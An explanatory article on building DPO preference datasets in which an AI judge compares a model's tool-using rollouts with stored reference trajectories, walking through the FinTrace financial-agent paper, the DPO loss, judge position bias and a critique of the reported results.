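# Building DPO preference datasets by having an AI judge compare a model's rollouts with reference trajectories

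## Preference pairs, rollouts and AI judges

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same task, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. One way to get such pairs is to start from a dataset that already holds a good solution to each task, written by a person or a stronger model. The model in training attempts the same tasks, and a judge, usually a strong language model, compares each attempt with the stored solution. The builders drop ties and pairs that the attempt wins. In the remaining pairs, the stored solution is the chosen answer and the attempt is the rejected one. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a dataset this way in *FinTrace*, for models that use software tools to answer financial questions.

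A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, consisting of the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. A plain answer is a one-step trajectory. A rollout is a trajectory that the model being trained produces, and a reference trajectory is a stored one that the judge compares with the rollout. The reference-wins filter keeps a pair only when the judge prefers the reference trajectory.

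A model trained on pairs like these could learn the quality the dataset's builders intended, the reference writer's habits or the judge's preferences, and the pairs alone may not show which. The builders hope that the chosen trajectories have more of the intended quality, such as correct and complete answers. But all the chosen trajectories come from one source and all the rejected ones from another, so the two sides also differ in length, layout, how often they call a tool, and other habits of the two writers. The judge then decides which pairs to keep, and its own preferences can influence that choice.

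### Origins

AI feedback is older than DPO. By 2022 developers commonly trained assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of answers, a separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward. This typically took tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model instead of people to judge harmlessness. One model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. A second model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles for choosing between them. The probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers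 found models trained on this mix more harmless than models trained on human labels alone. But with too much training, the models became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

About five months later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss computed on a fixed file of pairs. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about the autumn of 2023. Most DPO since then has relied on a strong model for its preference labels, and UltraFeedback (2023) was the first prominent open dataset labeled this way. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, open models from late 2025, still included a DPO stage in training, though Lambert sees DPO as a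 way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

DPO usually follows a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum. The SFT loss is this sum with its sign reversed:

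−log π(y | x) = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

Here x is the task, y is the example answer, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Lowering the loss raises this probability.

The terms after the bars show the limit of the method. When the model predicts the third token, it is given the example's first two tokens, not two that it generated. This is called teacher forcing. A model that tends to call the wrong tool at its second step will not encounter that situation in training, and nothing in the data marks the call as a mistake. *RLSR* (2025) attributes limited exploration and generalisation to teacher forcing, and notes that undesired behaviours can persist after SFT.

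SFT does have some effect on errors, because raising the probability of the example lowers the total probability of other continuations. But the loss does not distinguish bad alternatives from good ones, so it pushes down a sound alternative as hard as an equally likely error. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as reinforcement learning with the negative examples removed. Removing them prevents the collapse they can cause, but it also keeps the model closer to the source of its data, which limits how much it can improve in one round of training. Cao and colleagues added DPO for a similar reason. In their view, SFT alone does not teach a model to tell effective trajectories from ineffective ones.

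### From a preference to a loss

A preference pair consists of a task x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To train on it, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

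The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The higher-scoring answer can still lose, so the model allows for noisy judgments.

In RLHF a separate network has to learn the score. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can read it off the language model itself. They began with the usual RLHF objective, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting model. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. For the model π that does best on this objective, the reward of an answer is

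r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers to the task. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given task. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. The part that remains, β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the starting model does, is the implicit reward. Putting the implicit rewards of the two answers into the Bradley–Terry formula, and asking for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

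L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Training minimises the average of L over the dataset.

Most papers call the starting model the "reference model" and write it as π_ref. The name is easy to confuse with reference trajectories, but the two are unrelated. The reference model is a network, normally the model after SFT, that assigns a probability to each answer in the pair. A reference trajectory is a piece of text used as the chosen answer.

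The gradient shows what a training step does to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Writing r̂⁺ and r̂⁻ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, it is

∇L = −β · σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) · [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and training moves against it. The bracket therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) scales this push. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and it shrinks towards 0 as they rank it correctly by a wider margin, so those pairs contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

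### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40. The rejected answer is more likely, as expected if the model wrote it. Training begins from an exact copy of the starting model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, regardless of how much its two answers differ in quality.

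| | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | β × gap between changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Update A | −48 | −45 | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Update B | −53 | −50 | −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

Update A makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Update B makes both answers less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 20, but the loss is identical because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. Even after update A, the rejected answer is about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. This can happen because DPO rewards an increase in the chosen answer's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model, and doesn't require the chosen answer to become the more likely of the two.

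If β were 0.05 in this example, as in FinTrace, the same gap of 7 would reduce the loss only to 0.533, and reaching 0.403 would take a gap of 14. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from where it started. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.03 to 0.1.

Outcomes like update B are common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains, this is partly because log p changes faster the smaller p gets, so the rejected answer can dominate the training.

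The lost probability moves to other answers. To see which ones, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. They call this effect likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, but it can also move to worse ones. In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their theory links the problem to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly.

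### Where the answers come from

An answer is on-policy if the model in training, or a recent copy of it, produced it. It is off-policy if it came from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or an old dataset. In the original DPO recipe, both answers come from the starting model. Online DPO keeps the data more current by sampling new answers during training. At each step, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from the current model, had a judge label them and then updated the model. When a reference trajectory is paired with a rollout, the chosen answer is off-policy and the rejected one is on-policy. If the builders collect the rollouts only once, the rejected answers become less on-policy as training moves the model away from the copy that produced them.

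The second term in the gradient lowers the probability of the rejected answer. This does little to change the model's behaviour if the model would never give that answer, so builders want the rejected side to contain errors from the model's own rollouts. Cao and colleagues used rollouts from their SFT model for this reason, so that the rejected side would contain the redundant tool calls and incomplete reasoning that remained after SFT. Lambert likewise says that on-policy answers help the loss work on the right tokens.

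The reasoning is plausible but may overstate what the rejected answers contribute. Pan and colleagues showed mathematically that if the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are always newly sampled from the current model, DPO with a small β is close to plain SFT on the chosen answers.

### Judges and position bias

A judge is a language model instructed to assess other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to use one. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a task and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Scoring scales better when there are many answers to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. However, scores can miss subtle differences between two answers, and they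 tend to shift when the judge model changes. Building preference pairs from one rollout and one reference trajectory per task takes only one comparison per task, so the poor scaling of pairwise judging matters little here.

Zheng and colleagues also describe reference-guided grading, in which the judge checks an answer against a reference solution that it treats as correct. The reference-wins filter also shows the judge a reference, but as one of the two candidates being compared, so the judge can prefer the rollout.

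Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The usual test is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and measure position consistency, which is how often the judge reaches the same verdict. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 was the most consistent, but at only 65%. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. It still varies widely among newer judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed very little bias.

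The problem remains when the judge scores responses instead of comparing them. A judge that scores with a rubric picks from a list of described grades, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of the list affects the choice. Some judges favoured the first grade and others the last.

Two methods are commonly used to address position bias in pairwise judging. The stricter one is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The other is to assign positions at random, which requires only one judgment per pair. Over a large dataset, this keeps the bias from systematically helping one side, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts caused by the bias.

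Neither remedy helps if the judge rewards the wrong qualities. Oh and colleagues trained small models with online DPO, using judges of very different strength. With the weakest judge, a small reward model built on DeBERTa, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their own starting models, but in some cases their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

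## How the dataset is built, step by step

Cao and colleagues used a pool of 15,095 financial queries to build an 800-query benchmark that tests how well models use financial tools, and FinTrace-Training, a set of 8,196 trajectories for training them. Some of the queries come from four existing benchmarks, and others from papers, social media and blog posts about financial agents. The team wrote more to cover tools that the collected queries rarely needed. A model answers a query by calling tools on Financial Modeling Prep, a data service with 247 tools for information such as company accounts and share prices.

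A query about an invented company illustrates each step: "Did Harlow Foods have enough free cash flow to cover its dividends in each of the last three financial years?" Suppose its free cash flow in those years was $410 million, $380 million and $290 million, and its dividends were $250 million, $270 million and $310 million. The correct answer is that it covered its dividends in the first two years but not in the third.

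### Where the references come from

The team sent each query to one of three models, chosen at random: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose Gemini gets the Harlow query. It looks up the company's ticker symbol, requests three years of cash-flow statements, compares the figures and answers correctly. The record of this attempt becomes the reference trajectory.

All three models attempted each of the 800 benchmark queries, a judge picked the best attempt, and four financial experts reviewed every pick. When they found a mistake, a language model revised the trajectory and the experts reviewed it again, repeating this until it met their standard. The training references, by contrast, are single attempts at the remaining queries, and Cao and colleagues don't describe any expert review of them or any check of their final answers.

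Some of these references are therefore very likely wrong. The team had already marked the first attempts as successful or failed to estimate how hard each query was. An attempt counted as failed if it had an error along the way, such as a failed tool call, or a wrong final answer. Enough attempts failed to supply 45% of the benchmark queries. The team could have used these marks to remove bad references, but does not mention doing so.

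The three models that wrote the references also did poorly on the benchmark. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong or no answer) to 5 (fully correct), GPT-5.4's final answers averaged 3.00, Claude Opus 4.6's 2.65 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2.36. A 3 means some key facts are right but significant information is wrong or missing. The benchmark may be harder than the training pool, so these averages are only a rough guide to the quality of the references.

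Removing the 800 benchmark queries from the 15,095 leaves 14,295, but the training pipeline starts with 10,912. Cao and colleagues describe the 10,912 as queries that a model answered with the data service's tools, so the other 3,383 may be ones where it used none, though they do not say so. They also describe the 10,912 as coming from the whole query set, which could include benchmark queries, but elsewhere say that the training data come from the queries left over after they chose the benchmark.

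### Cleaning, length and the tool pool

The team made three changes to the text of each trajectory:

- It replaced the original system prompt, which contained instructions for a tool-calling format that the trained model would never meet in use.
- It deleted "ghost" tool calls, which the frontier model had written as plain text and which never ran.
- It moved any reasoning written alongside a tool call into a separate field, so that it appears where the Qwen3 models being trained normally put their reasoning.

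This tidying matters for DPO because the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. Any formatting quirk left on the chosen side would distinguish the two perfectly, and training would reinforce it.

Several filters then removed about a quarter of the 10,912 trajectories, leaving 8,196. The team dropped trajectories with no successful tool call, those in which every tool response was empty, and those longer than 16,384 tokens, counting the tool descriptions. It kept trajectories in which only some responses were empty, because most of them showed the model recovering by trying another tool or other parameters. Cao and colleagues do not report how many trajectories each filter removed. The length limit is awkward for a dataset about long tasks because it removes the longest examples.

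None of these filters checks the answer. If Gemini had misread Harlow's last dividend payment as $210 million and concluded that free cash flow covered the dividends every year, its trajectory would still have passed.

Each query also comes with a pool of 30 tools, because in practice a model has to pick the right tool from many similar ones. The pool always includes the tools used in the reference trajectory. Half of the remaining places go to the tools whose names and descriptions are most similar to those of the reference tools, and the other half go to tools picked at random. For the Harlow query, Gemini used two tools, one for symbol search and one for cash-flow statements. The other 28 places go to 14 similar tools, such as one for cash-flow growth, and 14 random ones, such as one for cryptocurrency prices.

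If the rollouts use the same pool, as the loss function implies, the reference has a small advantage. The pool contains every tool the reference needed, but it might lack one that an equally good approach would need.

### Why the two training stages use different queries

Cao and colleagues split the cleaned trajectories into two sets with no queries in common, one for SFT and the other for the preference pairs. They do not give the sizes of the sets or explain why they kept them separate.

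The likely reason is memorisation. SFT made about 16 passes through its data for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 7 for the 32-billion-parameter one. A model that had seen Gemini's Harlow trajectory 16 times could reproduce much of it from memory. Its rollout would then probably either tie with the reference, so that the filter dropped the pair, or lose because of a small slip. Neither outcome reveals much about the mistakes the model makes on new queries. In the second case, the two trajectories would also be nearly identical, which Razin and colleagues' theory links to likelihood displacement.

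Separating the sets has a cost. Every query used for SFT is one fewer for preference pairs.

### Generating the rollouts

Suppose the Harlow query is in the preference set. The best SFT checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, attempts it. Cao and colleagues do not explain how they decided which checkpoint was best. A rollout can take up to seven turns and 28,000 tokens, and its tool calls go to the live data service. The team lists these settings separately for the two model sizes, which suggests that each model generated its own rollouts and so had its own preference pairs.

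In its rollout, the model first calls the cash-flow growth tool by mistake and gets percentages that don't help. It then requests the cash-flow statement, but only for the latest year. It correctly reports that $290 million was not enough to cover $310 million in dividends, but doesn't mention the two earlier years.

Live tools make the rollouts realistic, because the model has to deal with real responses to its own calls. But the reference is older than the rollout, so the two may use different data. If Harlow published new accounts in between, "the last three financial years" would refer to different years in each trajectory, and both answers could be right.

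The turn limit can also decide a comparison, because a rollout that runs out of turns has no final answer and will almost certainly lose. Cao and colleagues don't report a turn limit for the frontier models' attempts, so some rollouts may have lost because they were allowed fewer turns.

### The judge's instructions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each rollout with its reference. It receives the query, a summary of the available tools and the two trajectories, labeled "Response A" and "Response B" in random order. The prompt lists four criteria:

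- **Correctness:** whether the final answer is accurate given the tool results.
- **Tool usage:** whether the model called the right tools with the right parameters, and did so efficiently.
- **Completeness:** whether the answer covers every part of the question.
- **Coherence:** whether the reasoning is clear and the answer well structured.

The judge must return one of three verdicts, "A is better", "B is better" or "same quality", with an explanation of two or three sentences. For Harlow, it should prefer Gemini's trajectory, which covers all three years and wastes no calls. The rollout contains no false statements, but it loses on completeness and tool usage.

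The judge has no answer key, so it can check an answer only against the data in the trajectories. That is enough to catch a misread dividend figure if the judge checks the numbers. If both trajectories reach a wrong answer, the judge can still prefer one of them, and a wrong reference can become the chosen example. The prompt also gives no weights to the four criteria, so the judge has to decide whether a correct but messy trajectory is better than a tidy but slightly wrong one.

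Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote roughly a third of the references. If Sonnet is biased toward text from related models, it would favour those references over the others.

In their main text, Cao and colleagues describe this step differently, with the benchmark's evaluation protocol used to compare the rollout with the reference. That protocol has nine metrics, three calculated by formulas and six graded from 1 to 5 by a judge. It would be a poor way to choose between a rollout and its reference, because some of the metrics measure closeness to a reference. Tool-calling F1, for instance, measures how far a trajectory's tool calls overlap with the reference's, and step efficiency compares the number of turns. If the team used the training references as the references for these two metrics, the training references would automatically get full marks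 on both. The appendix's account is probably more accurate, because it includes the judge's name and the full pairwise prompt.

### Applying the filter

The Harlow pair passes the reference-wins filter, so Gemini's trajectory becomes the chosen example and the rollout becomes the rejected one. If the rollout had covered all three years, the judge might have declared a tie or preferred the rollout, and in either case the filter would have removed the pair. Cao and colleagues say this rule ensures a clean preference signal.

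The paper does not report how many pairs remained or what share the filter removed, so readers cannot tell whether it removed a few doubtful cases or half of the data. It also does not report how many of the discarded pairs were ties and how many were wins for the rollout. The 8,196 trajectories in FinTrace-Training are the total before the division into two sets, so each model must have trained on fewer than 8,196 preference pairs.

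A rollout can reach 28,000 tokens, but DPO training used a maximum of 16,384, and it is also unclear how the team handled rollouts over that limit. If the team left them out, the model never trained on its longest failures. If the team truncated them, training missed the end of the trajectory, where the final answer should be.

### The loss over a whole trajectory

A trajectory alternates between text that the model writes and data that the tools return. The team applies DPO to the whole trajectory but masks the tool responses, which means that the loss skips their tokens. Let z_j be 1 if the model wrote token j and 0 if the token belongs to a tool response. The masked log-ratio of a trajectory τ is

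R(τ) = Σ_j z_j · log[ π(τ_j | x, P, τ_<j) / π₀(τ_j | x, P, τ_<j) ]

where x is the query, P is the pool of tools, τ_j is token j, and τ_<j is everything before it. The starting model π₀ is the SFT model. In the DPO loss, R(τ) replaces the ordinary log-ratio for both the chosen and the rejected trajectory. The team used the same mask during SFT.

Masked tokens remain in τ_<j, the context for the tokens that follow. The model therefore learns how to use Harlow's cash-flow figures once it has them, but it doesn't learn to predict them. Cao and colleagues justify the mask on the grounds that the figures come from the data service and are not part of the model's behaviour. Training a model to predict tool responses could also encourage it to make up financial data.

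The mask also matters because tool responses can contain far more tokens than the model's own text. Suppose Gemini's trajectory has 700 tokens of its own text and 4,500 tokens of tool responses. Without the mask, if training raised the log-probability of each tool token by 0.002, the total for the trajectory would rise by 9. With β at 0.05, this would reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.493, even if the model's reasoning and tool calls had not changed. In the rejected trajectory, training would lower the probability of Harlow's accounts, although they are accurate.

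*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) also masks tool responses when using DPO to train agents on simulated tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) masks them in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns when to act or refuse rather than how to imitate a tool.

The mask doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. In the Harlow rollout, requesting the latest cash-flow statement was sensible, but it belongs to the rejected trajectory, so the loss pushes its probability down along with that of the mistaken call to the growth tool. The loss also pushes up the probability of Gemini's similar request in the chosen trajectory, which may cancel some of this effect. Cao and colleagues suggest assigning credit to individual steps as one way to improve on their results.

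### Other ways to choose the pairs

Builders don't need a stored reference for every pair. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) made all its pairs from the model's own samples. Plaut collected trajectories from 27 model configurations and paired those whose scores were far enough apart. *CoME* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a reference only when all of the model's samples failed.

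| | Chosen | Rejected | Condition for keeping a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, FinTrace | Frontier model's trajectory | Model's own rollout | Judge prefers the frontier model's trajectory |
| Liu and colleagues, LLM-jp-4 | Best of four samples | Worst of four samples | Best scores above 6 out of 10 and leads by at least 2; neither answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other |
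| Plaut | Higher-scoring trajectory from any of the models | Lower-scoring trajectory for the same task | Scores differ by at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, CoME | Best correct sample, or the dataset's own solution if all ten samples are wrong | A wrong sample, or a correct one with flawed reasoning if all ten are correct | The samples offer such a contrast |

LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese language models. To build its preference data, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score four answers to each prompt. For safety prompts, they used a scale from 1 to 5 and accepted a pair if the chosen answer scored at least one point higher than the rejected one. This produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Most of the prompts came from the SFT data, a source that Cao and colleagues avoided. Memorisation is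 less of a problem here because no pair contains a stored answer that the model could copy.

Because the same model writes both answers, differences between them can't come from two writers' habits. The length condition also limits differences in length, which a judge might reward for the wrong reason. But the chosen answer can only be as good as the best of the model's four attempts. If none of them scores above 6, the prompt produces no pair, whereas a good reference could still show the model what to do.

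Prompts whose four answers all get similar scores also drop out. This may be why one set of maths prompts produced 5,000 pairs for the smaller model when it reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their length limits may also have contributed.

Plaut started with 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Running 27 model configurations on every task produced 3,888 trajectories, and two evaluator models scored each one for safety and helpfulness. The trajectories form 50,544 same-task pairs. Between 2,093 and 13,380 of these (about 4% to 26%) met the required score gap, depending on the evaluator and on whether the scores were for safety or helpfulness. Requiring a gap excludes narrow wins, which a judge with only three verdicts cannot distinguish from clear ones.

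In this design, a model's trajectory can be chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. That weakens the link between the label and the model that wrote the trajectory, but doesn't remove it. Plaut added OpenAI models because none of the open-weight models did well on safety. With GPT-5 mini as the evaluator, four of the GPT-5 models averaged above 2 for safety, while no open-weight model averaged more than 1.42. The chosen safety trajectories must therefore lean towards OpenAI's models and whatever habits they share. Most of the rejected trajectories also came from models other than the one in training, so they are less likely than FinTrace's rollouts to show that model's mistakes.

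A judge can also compare rollouts with each other, without a reference. Agarwal and colleagues had a judge compare four rollouts from the model in training, two at a time. Each rollout earned 1 point per win and half a point per tie, so no verdict was discarded, and its total became part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

CoME is a model that operates phone apps. Its training data include the correct action and written reasoning for each step. Liu and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each action and checked them without a judge, by comparing each attempt's action with the labeled one. To rank the reasoning, they trained reward models to estimate how much each stage of reasoning raised the probability of the correct action. They used the dataset's own reasoning as the chosen example only when all ten attempts were wrong.

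Even this limited use of references seems to have made the model worse. Liu and colleagues trained CoME with and without these pairs on two datasets, each time with two different mixes of the other pairs. In all four comparisons, leaving them out raised the share of correct actions by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. They attribute this to the difference in style between the labeled reasoning and the model's own. But these pairs also came from the hardest actions, which the model got wrong in all ten attempts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the references from the effect of task difficulty.

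## What models trained on such a dataset did

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on FinTrace-Training. After SFT, the DPO stage made the larger model much better and the smaller one slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the final answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. An unfinished trajectory is one that ends without a final answer.

| Model and stage | Unfinished trajectories | Answer quality | Answer quality of finished trajectories (estimate) |
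|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 10.2% | 2.52 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 16.3% | 2.35 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | 43.9% | 1.93 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3-32B after DPO | 5.8% | 2.71 | 2.82 |

DPO also raised the 32B model's "pass rate" from 2.05 to 2.96. Despite its name, this is another score from 1 to 5, and it measures only factual correctness.

### Better answers or more answers

The scoring rubric gives a missing answer a 1, so a model that often fails to finish gets a low average even if the answers it does give are good. The last column of the table removes this effect. If u is the share of unfinished trajectories and each of them scores 1, the average quality of the finished ones is

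q = (average score − u) / (1 − u)

For the 32B model, q rises only from 2.66 to 2.82. If q had stayed at 2.66 while the unfinished share fell to 5.8%, the overall average would still have reached 2.56. Finishing more often therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gain in answer quality and, by the same calculation, a similar share of the gain in pass rate. For the 8B model, finishing less often accounts for about three fifths of the decline.

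The estimate may understate how much the 32B model's answers improved, because the queries it couldn't finish after SFT were probably harder than average, and it finished most of them after DPO. Even so, all four values of q lie within about 0.2 of each other. When these models reached an answer, its quality depended little on their size or on whether they had been trained with DPO.

### Why the two sizes differed

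Cao and colleagues attribute the contrast to tool accuracy and to the room left in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The two are connected because tool responses take up context. In the Harlow rollout, the mistaken call to the growth tool used a turn and some of the context. A model that often picks the wrong tool can reach the limit before it has enough data to answer.

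Both models had the same turn and token limits during testing, so any difference in how many turns and tokens they had left came from how they used them. Testing them again with higher limits would show how much the limits matter. If the explanation is right, much of the 8B model's decline should disappear.

The 32B model's answers also scored well below the 8B model's after SFT, before DPO began. The 32B model's SFT used a learning rate five times as high and larger batches, while the DPO settings were almost identical for the two models. Some of the 32B model's gain from DPO may therefore have come from repairing a poor SFT stage, and the experiment can't show whether DPO generally works better on larger models.

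### Did the rejected set contain unfinished rollouts?

The preference dataset probably included rollouts that ended without an answer. The team generated rollouts under the same limits as in testing, and its filtering rules don't exclude those without an answer. The judge would nearly always prefer a finished reference to such a rollout, so the pair would pass the filter that keeps pairs where the reference wins.

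Unfinished rollouts would also have made up a much larger share of the 32B model's rejected examples than of the 8B model's, about 57% compared with 16%. These estimates assume that each model failed to finish as often on the preference queries as it did in testing after SFT, and that the reference beat every unfinished rollout and 60% of the finished ones.

The 32B model may therefore have learned mainly to stop calling tools and answer. This inference fits the results. The chosen trajectory would end in an answer and the rejected one in another tool call, and DPO can reinforce that difference without teaching the model anything about finance. The inference would also explain why the 8B model gained less, but not why it finished less often than before.

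It is unclear how the team handled rollouts above the DPO length limit. Leaving them out would have removed many that ran out of context, but not all those that ran out of turns. Truncating them would have cut the answer from some that did finish, making the contrast even stronger. Outsiders couldn't check, because in August 2026 the dataset page from Cao and colleagues still listed the preference data as "coming soon".

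A simple test would be to repeat the DPO stage using only pairs in which both trajectories reach an answer. If the 32B model's gain mostly disappeared, the original gain came mainly from learning to reach an answer.

### One judge for filtering and scoring

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both selected the preference pairs and scored the trained models, on similar criteria. If it favours a certain layout or way of explaining, its selections could pass that preference into the training data, and it would then score the result as an improvement. Any bias towards Claude Opus 4.6's references would add to the problem. Cao and colleagues compared Sonnet's scores with those of human annotators and another judge, but not for the trained models.

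Tool-calling F1 doesn't involve the judge, but it still depends on the three models that generated the training references. It measures overlap with the benchmark's references, which began as trajectories from the same three models, so a model can raise its F1 by imitating how they call tools.

The share of unfinished trajectories fell from 43.9% to 5.8%. This is the most reliable result in the experiment because it doesn't depend on the judge's preferences or on similarity to a reference. A model could also finish more often by answering before it has enough data. That doesn't seem to have happened at 32B, where the finished answers scored slightly higher after DPO, although the same judge gave those scores.

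### The earlier experiment with Qwen3.5-9B

In an earlier version of the paper, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B instead. SFT and DPO both improved its intermediate steps. The share of trajectories with the lowest score for choosing relevant tools fell from 15.0% before training to 7.6% after SFT and 5.1% after DPO. The share with the lowest score for making progress at each turn fell from 25.9% to 14.7% and then 14.0%, so nearly all of that drop came from SFT.

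The final answers remained very poor. The share receiving the lowest score fell from 93.3% before training to 85.7% after DPO. The share scoring at least 3 was 5.1% after SFT and 5.5% after DPO, a difference of about three answers if the test used all 800 benchmark queries. Cao and colleagues say that DPO suppresses bad trajectories because it penalises them directly, but that better intermediate steps had not yet led to substantially better answers.

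It is risky to compare the trained models' scores with the benchmark's leaderboard, because the two tests must have differed in some important way, perhaps in how many tools the model had to choose from. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.79 for relevant tool calls in the training experiment but only 1.27 on the leaderboard. Qwen3-32B's pass rate of 2.96 after DPO would put it almost level with GPT-5.4, at 3.00, and above the other two models that wrote the references, which would be a remarkable result for a model trained using those references.

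### The missing comparisons

Cao and colleagues compare DPO with the SFT model it started from. This shows the combined effect of new queries, new references, rejected rollouts and the judge's filter. Three further training runs would help to separate them:

- **The same pairs without the filter.** The reference would be the chosen example in every pair, including ties and pairs that the rollout won. If this worked equally well, the judge's verdicts would have added little.
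- **More SFT on the same references.** DPO made about six passes through references that were new to the model. Continued SFT on them would show whether the rejected rollouts contributed anything. Pan and colleagues' result, that DPO can come close to SFT on the chosen answers, makes this comparison especially important.
- **The dropped wins with their labels reversed.** When the judge preferred the rollout, the rollout would become the chosen example. The label would then follow the judge's verdict instead of always favouring the reference. If this model did better, it would suggest that always choosing the reference had taught the first one some unhelpful habits.

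The evaluation would also need scores from a judge not used in the filtering, or at least a check of the final figures against a known answer.

### Results from similar agents

Other teams have trained agents on pairs of a stronger model's trajectory and a weaker model's failure, but used a different test instead of the judge. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025) used checks on formatting and on the reasoning path to build about 875 pairs for a web-search agent. The chosen answers came from a 32B model and passed the checks, while the rejected answers came from the 7B model being trained and failed them.

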